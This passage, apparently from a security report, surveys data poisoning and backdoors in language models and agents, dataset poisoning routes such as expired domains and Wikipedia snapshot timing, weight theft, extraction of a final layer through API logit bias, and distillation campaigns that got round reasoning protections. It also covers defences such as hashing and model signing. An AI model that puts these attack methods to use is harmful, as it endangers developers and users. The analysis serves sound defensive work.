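Souly and colleagues acknowledge large gaps. Their main backdoor produced gibberish, which is a nuisance but would not help anyone steal data. The largest model they tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining (the main training on web text) survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme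 for smuggling out data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 250-document study. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker, who could change the script at any time.

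One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests with the path trigger, and in about half of single tries. With the rare string, it produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 10.5 percent of requests.

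The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. With the path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7 percent result, while the conversations produced 3.2 percent. A filter that looks for suspicious transcripts could therefore miss the more effective poison.

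But 0.1 percent of this dataset was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never fired in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger they tried. With 2,500, it fired on at most 1.4 percent of requests after all training was complete. These were single runs. The documents were also only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study.

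The number 250 therefore shouldn't be treated as universal. The more general claim that size does not protect a model is better supported. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, all three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, and the attack's success rate with the path trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest.

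Evidence on whether poison survives later training is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 2 percent poison. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then disabled it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), harmless reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, strengthened a backdoor that had hardly ever fired.

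These experiments differ in too many ways to yield a general rule about whether poisoning survives later training, so for now neither developers nor attackers can rely on a particular outcome.

### Getting poison into a dataset

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned data directly into the datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways an outsider without that access could get it there.

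Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because copying the images would cost too much or raise legal problems. Each user of such a dataset has to download the images, sometimes years after its makers looked at them. By then some of the domain names may have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and users see different images.

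"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. The attacker could not change the captions, so the researchers also simulated replacing images that already had useful captions, chosen from websites that would cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

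To check whether people still downloaded these old lists, they bought several expired domain names for each of ten datasets and logged visitors without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Their other method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site but publishes full snapshots on a schedule, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. The snapshot process went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker could insert a false statement just before then, and it would stay in the snapshot permanently even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

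Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They call the estimate conservative in some respects, but it doesn't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or the bans that would surely follow. An attacker who wanted only a few hundred documents would need far less than 6.5 percent.

### What a hash can catch

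Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset makers publish a hash for each item. A program that downloads the dataset can then hash each item it receives and discard any that don't match.

Suppose a dataset's makers visit a page about car insurance in March and publish its address and hash. The site's domain expires in May, and an attacker buys it and rewrites the page. When Heron's developer downloads the page in June, its hash doesn't match the published one, so the program discards it.

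If the attacker had instead altered the page in February, the makers would have computed their hash from the poisoned version in March, and the hash would still have matched in June. A signed record of the training data would also fail to reveal poisoning that happened before the record was made.

Hashes can't catch the Wikipedia attack because the poison is already in the snapshot when anyone first computes a hash. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested that Wikipedia either copy articles in random order over a whole day, or hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Neither is possible for the web as a whole, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with.

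Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

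After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the makers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, a free program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. This one change to a shared tool could protect most users, provided they switch it on. Three newer datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes. Even published hashes do little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes before the warning, but for each one, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

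### How well filters work

Developers filter web text heavily before training, mainly to improve its quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much poisoned text would pass through this filtering if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They used saved copies of pages and posted nothing on the live web.

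In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 percent had comments. When the researchers replaced real comments with poison, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. The pages then went through the filters of Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8 percent through, language filters passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 percent of the rest, which leaves about 5.5 percent. The chance that a page picked at random both accepts the poison and carries it into the training data is the product of the three main figures:

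0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer. Without the 3.4 percent factor, the success rate is about 4 percent, so the attacker would need some 6,300 pages, if all of them accepted the comment and Common Crawl copied them.

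However, the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might well be too few to create a backdoor.

One filter removed 94.5 percent of poisoned pages, but it also removed 92.8 percent of the pages with their original comments. The filters assessed each page as a whole, and the poison barely affected the results. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In their tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

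They also tested the effect of such claims by training models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1 percent poisoned data, a model of 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor.

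Inspecting suspicious data on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

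The researchers explain that the model needs a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data links the odd behaviour to the name. Clean examples without the name supply that link. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The experiment with number lists depends on both models starting from the same weights, but the researchers found similar effects without that condition when they used old-fashioned bird names and mislabelled pictures of digits. An auditor who tested the 5,000 lists separately would have declared them safe.

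### Poisoning outside the laboratory

People are openly trying to poison commercial models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, which started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. According to AdNews, such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so a false page can affect it immediately, much as in prompt injection. The incident therefore doesn't show that any model had learned the claim in training.

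TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the activists' aim as making the models useless. General damage of that kind depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the 250-document result gives the activists little reason to expect success, though it is more encouraging for a criminal who wants one narrow backdoor.

TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. This suggests that producing a poisoned model is cheap, but getting people to download it, or getting poison into another company's training data, is a separate problem.

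To look for real attacks of the kind they had described, Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for websites that had changed both owner and content. They found nothing malicious, but the search covered only one method of attack. A good backdoor would also leave few signs in a finished model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the finished agents never produced the malicious command. A company could run such a model for a long time without noticing the backdoor, unless it used tools designed to detect it.

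## Model theft by copying files and by copying behaviour

Unlike poisoning, model theft doesn't change what a model does, but it gives someone else the use of it. The term can mean copying the weight files, calculating some of the weights from the model's answers, or training another model on those answers. The last two are forms of model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour through queries.

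Suppose Heron's developer keeps its next model, Heron 2, closed and sells access only through an API.

| Act | What the thief needs | What the thief gets | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Access to a machine or backup that holds the files | Heron 2 itself, ready to run | Security around the files and the people who can reach them |
| Parameter recovery | An API that gives detailed numbers about each prediction | One layer of Heron 2 and a measurement of its size | An API that reveals less |
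| Adversarial distillation | A large number of answers, a model to train and the computing power to train it | A different model with some of Heron 2's abilities | Blocking the queries, or making the answers less useful for training |

Someone with the weights can run Heron 2 indefinitely and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can cut off a distiller's access partway through, but the distiller keeps the answers already collected.

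### Copying the weight files

Weight files are small for something so expensive to make. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes, which still fits on a portable drive but is harder to send over a network unnoticed.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to get at the files and proposes five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences should probably stop.

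| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
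| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access, and using hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running. The researchers thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

Companies have said little about where they stand on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop most attackers other than states, which is close to SL3, except that Anthropic left out sophisticated insiders. Because the weight files are large, one of the measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Google's safety framework from the same year recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but doesn't show that Google has reached those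 levels. Outsiders can't easily check either company's security, partly because a full description of the defences would help attackers.

The best-known confirmed leaks, of Meta's Llama and an older model from the French developer Mistral, required no elaborate hacking. The Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 under the name "miqu", and the company confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. Signing the files would not have prevented this, because a signed model still runs after it is stolen. Both leaks show how hard it is to keep control of weights after giving them to outsiders, but they are little evidence of whether a state could break into a leading company.

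### Recovering parameters through queries

In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could calculate one layer of a commercial model. Their attack used the last step of a prediction. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

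z = W · g

Here g is the list of h numbers, W is the table of weights in the final layer, and z is the list of scores. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, z has 50,000 entries, but they are all computed from only h numbers, so they can vary in at most h independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h prompts can find h by counting those ways with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. The same calculation gives W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

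OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias that raised the scores of chosen tokens. By pushing different tokens to the top and then correcting for the bias, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that extracting that model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

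OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The simplest remedy is to stop customers from using the bias together with the reported probabilities, though this inconveniences developers who have good reasons to combine them.

The attack never produced a working copy of a model. It depends on the final layer being a simple multiplication, so it does not extend to the rest of the model. If Heron 2 had 13 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 5,000, its final layer would contain 250 million parameters, or about 2 percent of the total.

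### Five ways to distil a model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, calls distillation authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and breaks the developer's terms of use. A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal calculations, whereas an outsider usually gets only the teacher's text output.

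The most valuable text is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The bare answer to a maths problem teaches a student little about solving the next one. Companies therefore tend to hide the full reasoning, and three of the Forum's five methods are ways to extract it.

The most direct technique is chain-of-thought exfiltration, in which the distiller sends difficult problems, asks for the reasoning as well as the answer, and saves everything as training examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

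In chain-of-thought critiquing, the distiller supplies a piece of reasoning and asks the teacher to improve it. The corrections reveal how the teacher would have approached the problem.

Autograding exploits the common practice of having one model grade another's work. The distiller asks the teacher to explain its grades in full, including its criteria and how it spotted errors. The distiller can also use the grades themselves. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so Claude served as a reward model, which scores a student's attempts in reinforcement learning.

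The other two methods can work without visible reasoning. In what the Forum calls prompt generation for reinforcement learning, the teacher and student answer the same prompts while another model, the discriminator, learns to tell their answers apart. The student then trains to produce answers that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. In synthetic data generation, which is simpler, the distiller saves the teacher's answers to carefully chosen prompts and fine-tunes the student on them.

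All five have innocent uses. A teacher might want worked solutions for a class, and an insurer might want a model to explain how it graded a claims letter. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

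The Frontier Model Forum is concerned about safety as well as lost business. A student model can acquire a teacher model's coding skills but little of its safety training, and the student's owner may then release it with weaker safeguards.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers.

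Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

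| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The published figures cover different periods, and Alibaba's period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding all the figures together would count some exchanges twice. The increase since February is still striking, though better detection could explain part of it.

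Some of these exchanges began with real customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. The DeepSeek requests included working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi reportedly answered its users with its own model and later replayed their conversations to Claude.

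Moonshot and DeepSeek also got around Anthropic's protection of Claude's reasoning. Claude returned a code instead of the raw reasoning, and Anthropic's system could use the code to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The companies saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the code back into the full reasoning text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used the few successful techniques on a larger scale.

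A company can also distil Claude without sending it any questions. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediary services between users and Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect their answers.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has access to the traffic. But Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has cited the campaigns to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, which gives its account some support, but outsiders cannot check its counts.

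### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of these six companies are also among the seven that Anthropic named.

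The agencies say distillers reach the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, services that combine access to many models, and proxy resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another. The distilling companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

The advisory recommends three measures. AI companies should look for suspicious prompts and accounts, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less valuable. They should also compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

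Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model with open weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it would normally be authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

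### Why limits on single accounts fall short

The February figures make it possible to work out how busy an average account was:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

The total for the three companies is slightly higher, at 16.55 million exchanges, but the average per account is still under 700. A programmer using a coding agent could send that many requests in a few days, because an agent may make a separate request for each step. A limit of 1,000 exchanges a month would not have stopped the average account, even if all its exchanges had taken place in one month.

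A limit of 100 would have forced the distillers to use 160,000 accounts, while making Claude nearly useless to many paying customers.

The later disclosures include dates for several campaigns, so it is possible to estimate daily use.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
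| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | Up to 860 |
| Moonshot, customer requests sent to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |

A daily limit of a few hundred exchanges per account might have slowed Alibaba at its peak, and perhaps Zhipu, but it would have missed the typical account in the other campaigns. Averages also don't show the busiest accounts. In February, Anthropic said Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 each. Limits on single accounts therefore catch careless distillers and raise costs for the rest, but they don't stop someone who can keep opening accounts.

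Uren describes a trade in opening accounts, with suppliers of foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents, and agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit people for in-person identity checks. Chinese customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price for Claude. Transfer stations can afford this partly because they use free sign-up credits, divide one subscription among several customers and sell records of the conversations to AI developers. Some charge for a leading model but use a cheaper one, so a developer who buys the records might not be getting Claude's answers.

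Most customers in this market may not be involved in distillation. They include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

*Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru has counted more than 10,000 transfer stations. Cimpanu notes that businesses commonly use the same kind of proxy server to store repeated queries and reduce their bills. The presence of a proxy is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

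Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together, but it can do this only for traffic it sees. If a distiller divides its questions among Claude, GPT and Gemini, the companies may have to share information to recognise the campaign.

### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic has also tried to reduce what distillers can learn from each exchange. Customers now see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Since the end of August 2026, new API accounts have been unable to edit earlier parts of a conversation with some of the newest models, because such edits are a common way to extract the full reasoning.

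许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test of how well the summaries protect against distillation. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries. The summaries made distillation less effective, but the student still did well. Without its score before distillation, it is unclear how much the student learned from the summaries.

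Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, the figure refers mainly to reasoning, so it does not mean distillers receive 90 percent fewer answers. Anthropic also measured the reduction itself, on its own platform. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that conversations developers buy from other services are harder to stop.

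Defences against distillation also burden honest customers. Anthropic warns that customers may need to adjust software that shortens long conversations or changes a model's tools partway through. Its filters mistakenly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. Anthropic has also lost income, since 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A company that doesn't block distillers keeps that income, at least until their models start to take its customers.

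Subtly changing answers, as the agencies advise, is riskier than blocking. It resembles data poisoning, because the defender spoils the distiller's training data. A distiller who checks answer quality may notice, and the advisory says that some do. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller may get a worse answer without knowing it.

In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a different kind of hidden measure, invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which affected requests about AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the company's admission that they were "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place.

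### Whether distillation is theft

By February, Fortune (2026) was discussing where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Copying Heron 2's weight files is theft in the everyday sense, because the developer never offered them to anyone. A distiller gets answers that the developer sells to the public, but uses them in a way the contract forbids. Breaking a contract is usually a civil matter. The Frontier Model Forum's brief and Anthropic's February account describe distillation as "adversarial" or "illicit", not as theft.

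The accusation is stronger when it concerns how the distillers got access. Anthropic says the resellers used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. This would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers, and it would also harm the owners of the cards and keys. It is harder to call it theft when a company pays for an account in its own name and trains a model on the answers.

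American AI companies have faced a similar question about their own training data. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling also separated how a company obtains material from what a model learns from it, but it concerned copyright and decided nothing about distillation.

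In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models, Martindale reported.

Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and says that distillation is common across the industry. He is right that it is common, and Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't answer the charge of fraud. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared.

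The other big disagreement is over how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, which doesn't establish how much the answers improved their models. In February, Anthropic made the weaker claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its later research supports the idea that distillation can be powerful, since it found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

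*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that is worried about the practice, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 tests. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November (figures estimated from a chart). These changes don't closely match the timing of the reported distillation campaigns. Much of the period in which China caught up came before late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns had begun, and the gap widened again while they continued. Distillation could still have helped the Chinese models, because the lead also depends on how fast American companies improve.

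SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that test scores cannot separate these advances from the effects of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI industry relies on distillation. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers, and only the accused companies have everything needed to do that with their own models.

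## What a signature on a model proves

When the insurer downloads Heron from a hub, it needs to know whether it has the files that Heron's developer released. Model signing is meant to let it check. OpenSSF's AI/ML working group has produced free signing software, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and a common format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the format in June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, and thank contributors from Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat.

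### From three files to one signature

Suppose Heron consists of three files. One holds the weights. A configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number of layers. A tokenizer file lists the tokens and the number for each, which software needs to turn text into numbers for the model and the model's output back into text.

Heron's developer runs the signing software, which works in five steps.

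1. It computes a hash of each file. It can hash several files at once and split very large ones into parts.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a fixed form called an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open standard for statements about software. The fixed form matters because even an extra space would change what the developer signs.
4. It signs the statement with a secret key and puts the statement and the signature together in a DSSE envelope (short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
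5. It places the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a stranger needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Sigstore is a free, open-source signing service.

The bundle is a small separate file, usually called model.sig, stored next to the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so it works with any file format.

To verify Heron, the insurer's software checks that the signature is genuine and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

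| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | 03ab | 03ab |
| Tokenizer | 40b2 | e91d |

Verification fails if someone has changed the tokenizer file or if a file is missing. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, and the software reported a signature mismatch.

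If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine Heron's current weights with the tokenizer from an older version, and both signatures would be valid. A single signature over the whole list prevents this. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check would also catch changes to the files on the user's own disk.

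### Signing without a long-lived key

Traditionally, a publisher keeps one secret key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. The OMS software still supports such keys, but by default it uses a method that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends for every training system.

An engineer at Heron's developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the login service issues a token that confirms the engineer's identity. An automated training system can identify itself in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest with the matching secret key, which can then be discarded.

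Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log, whose structure lets outsiders detect any change to an old entry. The bundle includes the time of the entry and a proof that the log contains it. Someone who downloads Heron after the certificate has expired can therefore confirm that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid.

People call this "keyless" signing, although it briefly uses a key. It moves much of the risk from the key to the login account. A criminal who takes over the engineer's GitHub account can obtain a real certificate and sign a malicious version of Heron. The log would record this, but the developer would have to check it to find out. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its edition of the software, tells publishers to watch the log for entries under their own identity.

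The insurer also has to tell the software which identity to expect and which login service verifies it. The software has no default for these settings because anyone with an account can sign any file. A valid signature therefore means little until the user knows whose it is.

### What a signed statement can claim

A publisher can sign more than a manifest of hashes. CoSAI's paper, whose editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, recommends the "claimant model", in which someone makes a claim about a model and signs it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of claim. Any signed claim is an attestation.

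| Kind of claim | Example | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Heron's files have these hashes | Who made the claim, and whether the files match |
| Provenance | The developer trained Heron on this dataset with this code | Who made the claim |
| Other properties | Heron scored 82 percent on a certain test | Who made the claim, and perhaps the score, by repeating the test |

Red Hat's documentation overlooks this difference. It promises claims about integrity and provenance that users can verify "rather than having to just trust the model trainer". Users can verify integrity, but the insurer cannot confirm a provenance claim from Heron's files, because the dataset isn't in them. Repeating the training would be very expensive even if the developer handed over all the data. CoSAI is more careful, leaving users to decide whose claims to believe and to trust a signer less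 after a false claim.

CoSAI also describes three maturity levels for companies that adopt signing:

- At level 1, basic artifact integrity, the developer signs Heron's files as they are.
- At level 2, signature chaining and lineage, the insurer signs its fine-tuned model and links that signature to the one on Heron.
- At level 3, structured attestations, provenance and policy, signed records describe the training data, process and test results in a fixed format, and a company's software automatically rejects any model that breaks its rules.

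The paper describes these levels only in general terms and gives no test for whether a company has reached one. The OMS format mostly serves level 1. When the format launched, Maruseac and colleagues said fields for other information were still to come, and CoSAI expected later software releases to support signed provenance.

### Finding the models trained on a poisoned dataset

If someone discovered planted documents in a public dataset, everyone who uses a model trained on it would want to know. Signed provenance could show which models were trained on that dataset, and two kinds of record from ordinary software already come close to doing this.

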